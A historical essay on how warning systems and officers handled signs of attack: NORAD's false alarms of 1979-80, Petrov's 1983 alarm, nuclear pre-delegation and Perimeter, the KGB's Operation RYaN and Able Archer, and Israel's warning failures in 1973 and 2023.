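Each of the 3,703 routine conferences was held because sensors had picked up something real that was neither threatening nor ambiguous, or because technicians had moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings, so these were not false alarms of a nuclear attack. The other 147 conferences dealt with detections that might have been a threat to North America. Together there were about seven conferences a day, which gave the duty officers a great deal of practice at finding harmless explanations for warnings.

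NORAD kept no record of computer and communications faults before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only say that they might happen two or three times a year. In March 1978, Brzezinski (1978) had given Carter a much lower figure in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, telling him that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976, and that NORAD's commander had placed no confidence in any of them. A well-known false alarm occurred in October 1960, when the first of the missile-warning radars registered the moon rising over Norway as dozens of Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

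Real objects triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and generated a false report of a submarine-launched missile. Odom, woken at four in the morning, told his chief that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

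The following March, Soviet forces fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Based on the early part of one track, NORAD could not rule out Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon as the target. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, which ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the officers had been prudent to convene it. Independent sensors are of limited help in a case like this, because they can agree that a missile was launched without establishing where it is going.

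### Starting engines and launching missiles

SAC acted automatically to protect its bombers, without waiting for a conference. Its duty officer had orders to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of a missile attack, and the crews then ran to their aircraft and started the engines. In March 1980, SAC raised its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) that SAC had to react to every warning, "however unlikely", because its bombers were on the ground, where missiles could destroy them. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air, but by 1980 it no longer did. The cost-loss rule supports reacting to every warning, because running an engine for half an hour costs little and losing the bomber force would be a catastrophe. SAC could also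 stop at any point, since crews could shut down their engines and even bombers that had taken off could return, whereas missiles could not be recalled after launch.

Brown did not address how the Soviets might interpret the precautions. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their warning systems and go on alert themselves. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

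### Exercise data on a live system, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, of 1,400 missiles according to a later National Security Archive posting. The false warning came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system, and it looked real to NORAD staff at first.

The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President was supposed to command a nuclear war, though neither the President nor the defence secretary was on board. But within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the data they received directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the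 radars had detected none of the missiles.

In a report that Odom (1979) forwarded for the President's attention in *NORAD False Alarm*, Brown told Carter that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to give its formal assessment. The accounts disagree more about the nuclear forces. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert. Although Brown had a motive to play the incident down, his account is the better evidence because he was writing privately to the President within two weeks of it.

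Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum that this was a serious mistake and that somebody should have told him immediately, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who probably learned of the incident from the newspapers, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

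NORAD never found out exactly what had gone wrong. After four months of tests, its commander reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it (Hartinger 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of money. After the alarm, it got a test centre away from the mountain, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

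### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the screen at SAC showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launches. Within two minutes of the first display, SAC had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Six minutes after the first false display, the screen at SAC showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed nothing for 12 minutes, then 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly landed already. These details come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which Brown sent to Carter that week.

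The officers soon concluded that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers changed in ways that did not fit an attack, and each command post saw different information. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to tell everyone that there was no attack. In the Pacific, the crew of an airborne command post prepared for take-off in response. Because the conference itself was their trigger, they took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and they stayed up for several hours.

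The cause was a 46-cent electronic chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's test messages. NORAD continually sent these messages to the other posts to check that the lines were open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending out.

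Another false alarm occurred on the afternoon of 6 June. Hart and Goldwater say that NORAD had recreated the conditions of 3 June to find the fault. SAC started its engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. GAO lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but according to Brown's account and a White House note written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the alarm stayed below that level.

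NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of everything they transmitted. New software checked that each outgoing message matched the data behind it. A special telephone line between the command posts would stay open at all times until experts finished reviewing the whole system, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. SAC also rewrote its duty officer's orders. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors before he alerted the crews. This check took a few seconds and would probably have prevented both alerts.

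A famous story probably dates from these days. Gates wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which would mean November 1979, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account follows him. Kimball dates the call to 3 June. June fits better, because that alarm began in the middle of the night in Washington and the chip was producing numbers like 2,200. If the story is right, a telephone call between two of the President's advisers almost led to him being warned without a missile attack conference.

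### How good were the human safeguards?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the machines had failed but people had corrected the errors, and that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war. Brown went further and told Carter there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought this too reassuring. The same false warning might have looked much more convincing during a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. He also objected that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the organisation that had let the effects of one small fault reach the bombers. He was right about at least the first point. In November and June the decision was easy because the sensors detected no missiles. If NORAD's computers had displayed a false attack on the March evening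 when Soviet missiles were in the air, the officers would have had to work out which of the missiles on their screens were real.

Hart and Goldwater also raised the opposite danger, asking whether the officers could have recognised a real attack if false data had come first and everyone was busy looking for the fault. Brown shared this worry and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one. Although there were hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm in 1979 and 1980, the record cannot show whether officers would have missed a real attack, because none occurred.

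The senators also wanted the officers who judged whether an attack was under way to stay separate from those who would respond to it. They admitted that little formal study supported this, but they had a good example in the June alarms. SAC controlled the bombers and had reason to react at once, while NORAD could assess the same alarms without having to decide what to do with the bombers.

Repairs to the warning network took years. Brown reported in July 1980 that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the network still ran on incompatible computers and that its central command post had not yet received an uninterruptible power supply.

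### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, satellites in a new Soviet early-warning system gave a false warning that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the shift monitoring the system from a bunker south of Moscow.

The alarm came when tensions were already high. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and Soviet intelligence was searching, through Operation RYaN, for signs of a Western nuclear attack. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

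Petrov later said he treated the alarm as false partly because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he believed the military had rushed into service. Ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence in the first minutes because missiles from America would still have been below the radars' horizon. Petrov said he was never certain, and in one interview put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. He knew he was right only when no missiles arrived. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

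His argument about the five missiles was good but not conclusive. It depended on what he believed about American plans, and it would have misled him if an attack had begun with a small salvo. Without data from another instrument, he had asked which explanation fitted the reading better, as the American officers did in June 1980, but with much less evidence.

Petrov's word is not the only evidence for the alarm, because General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed it in the 1990s. But almost everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave at least fifteen years later. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack. He could not launch anything himself, and other officers would have had to pass on his warning. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented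 a war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. Russia had an interest in saying so, but this is a reasonable objection to the claim that Petrov alone saved the world. It is easier to show that he stopped a false alarm from reaching ageing, frightened leaders who would have had only minutes to assess it.

### If the leaders were dead

Every step in the American procedure led to the President, so an attack that killed him might have prevented any response. President Eisenhower addressed this by authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called pre-delegation. In the mid-1950s he let commanders use them to defend American territory against aircraft, according to the National Security Archive. In late 1959 he approved wider instructions that let senior commanders respond to a nuclear attack if they had no time to consult the President or could not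 reach him. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) made these instructions public.

The instructions varied in how much discretion they gave commanders. The National Security Archive describes firing at incoming bombers as "almost automatic", while other uses of nuclear weapons were subject to limits meant to prevent hasty decisions. Kennedy and Johnson appear to have kept the arrangement. When the documents became public in 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

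By 1968 these orders included a much more dangerous response that was close to automatic. Under a plan codenamed Furtherance, if an attack on the United States left the President dead or missing, commanders were to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which country had attacked or whether it had used nuclear weapons. The two Communist powers were by then bitter enemies, so the order could have destroyed one of them for an attack by the other.

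According to White House minutes, Defence Secretary Clark Clifford asked Johnson on 14 October 1968 to change this so that the response could be directed at either country alone. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, had called the existing situation "dangerous", and Johnson approved the changes the next day, according to the National Security Archive. The commanders kept their authority to respond but could now take account of who had attacked and how.

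In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. If the system lost contact with the political and military leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. These would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Perimeter was semi-automatic because the officers had to launch the rockets themselves.

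Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war by mistake less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. That removes the main reason to launch within minutes. But if the leader died, the final decision would fall to junior officers who could not ask anybody what had happened. The American nuclear expert Bruce Blair was uneasy that so few people would receive launch orders in such a heavily automated system. The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter the attack it was built to answer. Little about its later history is certain, because the Russian government has not released the records.

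### Current American policy

Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the Pentagon said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because the rule covers informing those decisions, it extends to the warning stage, where the alarms of 1979 and 1980 began. In the defence act it passed in December 2024, Congress added a narrower provision that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a presidential decision.

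The Pentagon has also said that it can launch missiles during an attack but does not rely on doing so. Neither the review's promise nor the 2024 act sets a minimum time for the decision to launch, or requires two kinds of sensor to detect an attack before the President decides.

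## Operation RYaN: the Soviet list of signs of a nuclear attack

The satellites that raised the false alarm on Petrov's shift could detect an American attack only after the missiles had launched. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, hoped to detect one days or weeks earlier, while Western leaders were still preparing to strike. In 1981 it started Operation RYaN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", and made the search for such preparations a priority for its officers abroad.

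### Why the KGB began to watch

Yuri Andropov, the KGB head who became Soviet leader in November 1982, announced the priority in secret speeches to his officers in March and May 1981. He told them "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", according to the texts published by the National Security Archive (2018).

One reason was the shortage of warning time. The fullest account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. It estimated that new radars and satellites had raised Soviet warning of land-based American missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30 by 1983. But late that year the United States began to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and by Soviet calculations these cut the warning for Moscow to about 8 minutes. The Pershing II's official range was too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists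 did not believe that figure.

The KGB also thought that the Soviet Union was falling behind. A CIA historical study considered whether the alert was only propaganda and concluded that genuine fear was closer to the truth. It is less clear how much Andropov himself feared an attack. In July 1981 he told the head of the Stasi, the East German security service, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, then added, "Maybe I am wrong."

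### The computer model and the list

RYaN combined two kinds of warning. The first was a computer model that the KGB had developed in the mid-1970s, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. It held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, which about 200 people supplied. The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferred 70, and regarded 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

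The score measured strength and did not directly measure intentions. The KGB assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead, but the United States had been much further ahead in nuclear weapons in the 1950s and had not attacked. A bad year for the Soviet economy could also push the score towards 40, even if the US government did nothing.

The KGB relied on its residencies, the offices it ran under cover in foreign capitals, to look for signs that an attack was being prepared. In February 1983 it sent them a directive with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. Moscow estimated that 7 to 10 days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to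 attack and the strike, so a scheduled report could easily have come too late.

The full list was much longer, and the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* counts 292 indicators in the KGB and Stasi papers. The surviving Soviet version, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The table pairs some of its entries with ordinary events that could produce the same sign.

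| Sign in the 1984 catalogue | Innocent cause |
|---|---|
| Many official cars parked at the White House | A reception, or a crisis that does not concern Moscow |
| Ministry staff at work in the evenings and on Sundays | A budget deadline |
| Former presidents arriving in Washington | A state funeral |
| A mass campaign for blood donors | A seasonal shortage |
| Mass slaughter of livestock and storage of the meat | Drought, or expensive feed |
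| Closure of the largest museums | Repairs |

The catalogue noted that museums might close "under the pretext of repair work", so a closed museum still counted as a sign of war even if an officer found builders inside.

Other entries were sensible. The KGB told its officers to watch for hospitals sending patients home and for censorship of the mail, and Britain's War Book contained both measures. The catalogue also listed the movement of nuclear weapons out of storage, which would be much stronger evidence than a full car park but is also much harder to see. The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) claimed coverage of 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77%. It admitted that the Stasi needed to do more work on political and military leaders and had no reliable way to monitor Western strategic nuclear forces, so the missing indicators included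 some of the most valuable.

### How the list confirmed the fear

Much of what is known about the collectors comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who defected to Britain. None of the London officers who worked on RYaN's political reporting believed that an attack was near, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They suspected that the residency was partly to blame because it had sent alarming reports to meet demand.

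KGB officers in London kept sending reports to Moscow. In March 1984 the residency took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as a matter "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. When the residency reported a local campaign for blood donors, which was on the list of things to look for, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. Officers usually did not name their sources, so an analyst in Moscow could not tell when a secret cable repeated public news.

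The KGB asked about blood donors because it feared war, then treated the answer as a sign that war might be coming. To interpret the answer, it needed to know how often British hospitals appealed for blood in an ordinary year.

A record of ordinary activity is called a *baseline*, and RYaN did not have a proper one at first. The KGB did not create a division to monitor the indicators around the clock until July 1984. In a 1986 report, the Stasi called it a "proven axiom" that analysts could judge unusual events only against a normal situation they had watched continuously. Yet the new indicators proposed in the same report included both an interruption and an increase in Western military travel to East Berlin. Another was intelligence services trying to keep up their usual routine when other events should have made them busier. An analyst who knew the normal level of traffic might learn something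 from any of these. Without that knowledge, an analyst could count more travel, less travel or an unchanged routine as a sign of attack, so none of them would be evidence of one.

Many of the signs also had the same cause. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 and that each sign is three times as likely before an attack as at other times. Five independent signs would raise the chance to about 2.4%. But one emergency would produce five signs that the catalogue lists separately: late work in ministries, crowded car parks, cancelled trips, officials who leave dinners early and ministers who return early from holiday. The American invasion of Grenada in October 1983 probably produced several of these. If the five always appear together, they provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is only about 0.03%. The catalogue grouped related signs under common headings, but it gave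 no weights and no rule for counting a group as one piece of evidence.

Some people inside the system understood this. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records General Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, warning against being deceived by the large number of Western measures and the indicators that pointed to them. He wanted to keep only the steps that an attacker could not skip. He also reasoned that a real surprise attack might set off few of the indicators, because about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness. Cynthia Grabo had made a similar observation about American lists. Two years after Shapkin's warning, the Stasi was still trying to collect as many indicators as possible and had not yet picked out the most reliable ones.

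### Able Archer, November 1983

Each autumn NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, at the end of a larger series that involved 300,000 troops by Soviet estimates. In the scenario, as Miles describes it in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then crossed into West Germany, and NATO eventually used nuclear weapons to stop them. The staffs tested new procedures for sending nuclear release orders. They also simulated moving their forces up through each stage of alert for the first time, whereas earlier exercises had begun at full alert.

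This was a hard test for the KGB's method, because a good rehearsal of a nuclear attack produces many of the same signs as a real one. The February directive had warned that the West might attack under the guise of manoeuvres. The KGB's 1984 catalogue was still inconsistent about exercises. It told officers to disregard unusual work by NATO staffs during large command exercises, but it also listed as a warning sign troops kept at high readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises".

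Parts of the Soviet armed forces did raise their readiness. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports that air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert and that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November the Soviet air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, add that fighter-bombers in East Germany were loaded with nuclear bombs and kept on 24-hour alert. Viktor Yesin, an officer of the Soviet missile forces, later recalled that his medium-range missiles were also on combat alert. The alert was over by 11 November.

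American intelligence saw no sign of the much larger mobilisation that it expected before a Soviet attack. According to The Conversation, the American general Leonard Perroots received warnings of the Soviet alert. He chose not to respond to it. The Advisory Board thought that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but had relied on instinct because nobody had told them what a Soviet alert might mean. If they had raised their own forces' readiness, Soviet officers would have seen a real alert during an exercise they already distrusted.

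### How dangerous was it?

The board read hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, and judged that the danger had been serious. It concluded that Soviet leaders had probably feared a real attack under cover of the exercise, and that the United States might have placed its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It criticised two American estimates from 1984 that had confidently dismissed the fear as propaganda. It said analysts should have asked both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow if they wrongly rejected it. This advice is sound even if the fear was exaggerated.

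Miles, Mark Kramer, Raymond Garthoff and several other historians disagree. They argue that Soviet leaders never believed Able Archer was hiding an attack and never considered striking first. Miles adds that RYaN could not have sounded the alarm because it was still a small research project. His best evidence is the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), a record of conversations held a month before the exercise. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, said that his service had filled seven binders with ideas. But nobody had made the main decisions or settled where the assessment centre would be, and only some residencies were sending fortnightly reports. This account is hard to reconcile with the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, which calls RYaN the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history.

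Soviet officers gave mixed testimony after the Cold War. Yesin said they knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not fully rule out a strike. Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, remembered great tension in 1983 but no sense of immediate threat, and thought the KGB had exaggerated what it did not understand. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not remember the name Able Archer, though he considered the wider autumn exercises NATO's most dangerous.

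The National Security Archive replies that eight days after the exercise, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. But Ustinov was also campaigning against the new American missiles, so he had reason to make NATO sound threatening. The lack of any mention in the available Politburo minutes doesn't settle the matter either, because Andropov was ill and made his main decisions from a hospital bed.

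Miles argues persuasively that RYaN did not cause the alert. The suspension of flights began on 4 November, before the exercise started, and Moscow did not ask its residencies about activity at American bases until the 8th or 9th. Soviet commanders knew roughly when the exercise would take place and seem to have timed their preparations accordingly. But Miles's description of a calm Warsaw Pact fits poorly with the loaded bombers. No evidence shows that the commanders came close to launching. They probably thought an attack unlikely and took precautions anyway, much as the American air force started its bombers' engines at every missile warning.

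### Was any response attached?

No known document states what Soviet leaders would have done if enough of the signs had appeared. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no link between the computer model and military plans, and no contingency plan based on the model's scores. One source reported that the Soviet Union would launch a nuclear attack within weeks if the score fell below 40, which was five points lower than the score in 1984. No other evidence supports this claim.

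Other evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the Soviet Union had planned a response to the signs. The February directive said that early warning would give the Soviet Union time for "retaliatory measures", which the National Security Archive takes to mean a first strike. The phrase could also have meant dispersing forces and sheltering leaders. General Valentin Varennikov recalled that in a 1983 exercise Soviet forces practised striking first after obtaining reliable data that the enemy had decided to attack. In January of that year the armed forces also introduced a special alert for a surprise attack already in progress, under which units would disperse, take shelter and prepare to launch. Its name suggests that the attack itself would trigger the alert, rather than signs collected from London or Washington.

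No one clearly had the authority to activate a response, either. Kryuchkov said that foreign intelligence could not take responsibility for the judgment alone, and the KGB had not decided who would. On the evidence so far, RYaN was a list of indicators with no agreed trigger and no fixed response. This was fortunate, because indicators such as the number of parked cars could not have supported an estimate high enough to justify a first strike. Under the rule for responses that may provoke a war, a strike that is certain to start one can be justified only if an attack is more than 50% likely, even on the unrealistic assumption that the strike would prevent all the damage.

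RYaN had no stand-down rule either. The KGB kept issuing reports on indicators of a sudden nuclear attack as the Cold War ended. One from September 1987 had the usual title even though it described plans to eliminate whole classes of nuclear missiles. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* includes another from April 1989.

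## Israel in 1973 and 2023: warning signs without a fixed response

Unlike the KGB, which collected signs of an attack that nobody was planning, Israel's intelligence services detected real preparations for an attack in October 1973 and again in October 2023. Senior Israeli officers spent hours discussing the signs each time, but no rule tied them to a response, and the officers did very little before the attack came.

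### The assumption about Egypt

In 1973 Israel had a small standing army and relied on reservists to fight any large war. Its plans assumed that military intelligence would give at least 48 hours' warning, roughly the time the reservists needed to reach the front with their equipment. The most likely enemies were Egypt and Syria, which wanted back the land Israel had captured from them in 1967.

Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, judged each warning against an assumption that Israelis came to call "the concept". The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry into the war, later described it as the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike deep inside Israel and cripple its airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

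This idea came from good sources inside Egypt and accurately described President Anwar Sadat's position until the autumn of 1972. Sadat then settled on a smaller war that did not require long-range bombers. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land, protected by its own anti-aircraft missiles.

By early October 1973, Syria had massed tanks opposite the Golan Heights, and Egypt had moved its army to the canal for what it called an exercise. The Soviet Union then began flying the families of its advisers out of both countries. Israeli analysts decided that Syria was nervous after losing a dozen aircraft in an air battle in September, and that the Egyptian exercise was real. A junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the paper on. On 5 October Zeira's analysts conceded that the Egyptian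 positions looked offensive. They still rated war unlikely because, as far as they knew, Egypt thought itself too weak.

One assumption can make any number of indicators useless in this way. Suppose that the chance of war in a given week is 1 in 1,000, and that five independent signs appear, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. Together they multiply the odds of war by 32, which raises the chance to about 3%. But if an analyst is certain that Egypt cannot attack, the estimate starts at zero and the same signs leave it there. The analysts needed separate indicators of whether the assumption still held, and they had none that worked. By October Egypt had received some Soviet Scud missiles, which were close to the kind of weapon it was supposedly waiting for.

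### The alert of spring 1973

Israel had been through a similar scare that spring, when intelligence sources warned that Egypt and Syria would attack in May. Zeira thought it unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, did not want to depend on Zeira being right, and the army began an alert called Blue-White that lasted until August. The alert involved few reservists, although people often describe it as a mobilisation. It consisted mostly of bringing forward purchases, new units and fortifications. Estimates of its cost vary, but are in the tens of millions of dollars.

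No attack came. Some of the money proved useful, because the army had some of the new equipment when war broke out in October. But because Zeira had been right, it was harder for Elazar to overrule him a second time. Becoming less willing to respond after earlier alarms came to nothing is called *alarm fatigue*.

Sadat later claimed in his memoirs that he had never intended to fight in May and had staged the scare. He also quoted Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, as saying that he did not take the third occasion seriously because Sadat had already made him mobilise twice, at ten million dollars a time. Sadat had an obvious reason to present a postponement as a trick, and some historians think he did consider attacking in May. If so, the spring warning was correct when Israel received it, and the Israelis drew the wrong lesson from it. In any case, Egypt called up and released reservists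 about twenty times in 1973, so another call-up in the autumn looked ordinary.

### Five hours instead of forty-eight

On 5 October Elazar put the standing army on its highest alert but did not call up the reserves, because he still expected a clear warning if war was coming. The warning reached him before dawn the next day. An Egyptian source had told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would begin around sunset.

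Elazar asked for a full mobilisation, while Dayan wanted a much smaller one. Shortly after nine, Prime Minister Golda Meir approved calling up more than 100,000 reservists. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, so the reservists had about five hours to mobilise.

The Agranat Commission held that Elazar should have asked for a partial call-up no later than the morning of 5 October, given the size of the forces across the lines. It thought he should have responded to the enemy's capabilities, even while his intelligence chief was reassuring him about its intentions. It also faulted him for having no detailed plan for an attack that came without the expected warning.

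*The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) recounts that Zeira refused to activate another source, the secret listening devices ("special means") that military intelligence had in Egypt, because the Egyptians might have discovered them. The commission called such a failure to use a vital source when it was most needed "a serious professional failure". Elazar reportedly believed that the devices were already on. If so, he took their silence as reassurance when they were actually off.

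### The night of 6 October 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel at 6.29 a.m. on 7 October 2023. Its fighters and others who crossed with them killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Most of what is known about the night before comes from internal investigations that the Israeli army and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published in early 2025. That November, a panel of former officers led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of the army's investigations. The panel accepted only ten as professional and comprehensive, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Israel National News reported that the panel still concluded that the army had not lacked intelligence.

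The best-known sign was the activation of Israeli SIM cards that the Shin Bet had planted among Hamas's elite force and could monitor. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that about 45 came on between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. A similar number had come on at the same time of year in 2022. According to Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*, intelligence officials discussing the cards before the attack noted that such activity occurred every few weeks. No earlier activation had led to an attempt to enter Israel, so officers assumed this one was part of a drill. But an Arabic account in El Balad, summarising an Israeli newspaper investigation, says that this time the cards also began to contact each other, which was unusual.

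Israeli security officials kept most of the other signs secret for more than two years. Fabian's *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels* lists them. Around midnight, intelligence reported that the underground command post of Muhammad Deif, head of Hamas's military wing, had become active. Other commanders also went into tunnels. Hamas members removed the covers from rocket-launching shafts, and its anti-tank units were making preparations.

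Officers could explain the warning signs innocently, since Hamas leaders might simply have been hiding after Israeli newspapers reported leaks from a cabinet meeting about killing them. The border had also been unusually quiet that Friday. One duty officer told investigators he had nothing to write in his daily report, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*.

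At 1 a.m. the Shin Bet wrote that "a sequence of concerning signs indicates Hamas is preparing for an attack", as quoted in JNS's *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct. 7*. In the same message, the agency judged that Hamas was not interested in escalation. Zeira's analysts had combined warning signs with reassurance in much the same way in 1973.

Around midnight, Yaron Finkelman, who headed the army's Southern Command, scheduled a full assessment for 10 a.m., then later moved it forward to 3 a.m. At 3.03 the Shin Bet warned other agencies that the signs might point to an attack, and at about 3.20 an aide woke the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi. While he waited to speak to Finkelman, Halevi wrote on a sheet of paper, "Do not think this is nothing." He worried about a raid by sea and one particular tunnel, but did not imagine a mass invasion.

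The generals spoke between half past three and half past four, depending on the account. They did not raise the alert level of the 671 soldiers on the Gaza border. Nobody woke the prime minister or the defence minister, or checked whether their military secretaries had read the written summary. The table shows how little resulted from the measures the generals did discuss or order. It draws on Ilnai, The Jerusalem Post, Israel National News and JNS's *IDF embroiled in investigating itself in the wake of Oct. 7*.

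| Measure | What happened before 6.29 a.m. |
|---|---|
| More drones over Gaza | One searched part of Gaza City; accounts differ on whether a second arrived |
| Attack helicopters moved south | The air force received a request to have them there by 8 a.m.; accounts differ on whether any moved earlier |
| An extra air-defence battery | Nobody carried out the order |
| Troops at the mouth of the tunnel | None went |
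| Troops at Zikim beach | A small boat came; no extra troops did, because a squad already went there every morning |
| Commanders recalled from leave | Brigade commanders came back, but battalion commanders stayed at home |
| A Shin Bet and police team of about a dozen | It went to the border, where Hamas killed many of its members |

### Why they waited

Halevi and his colleagues were afraid of losing the SIM cards as a source. At 3.30 a senior operations officer, Shlomi Binder, called the air force to say there were warning signs from Gaza, but that it should do nothing conspicuous. The man he spoke to went back to sleep until the sirens woke him.

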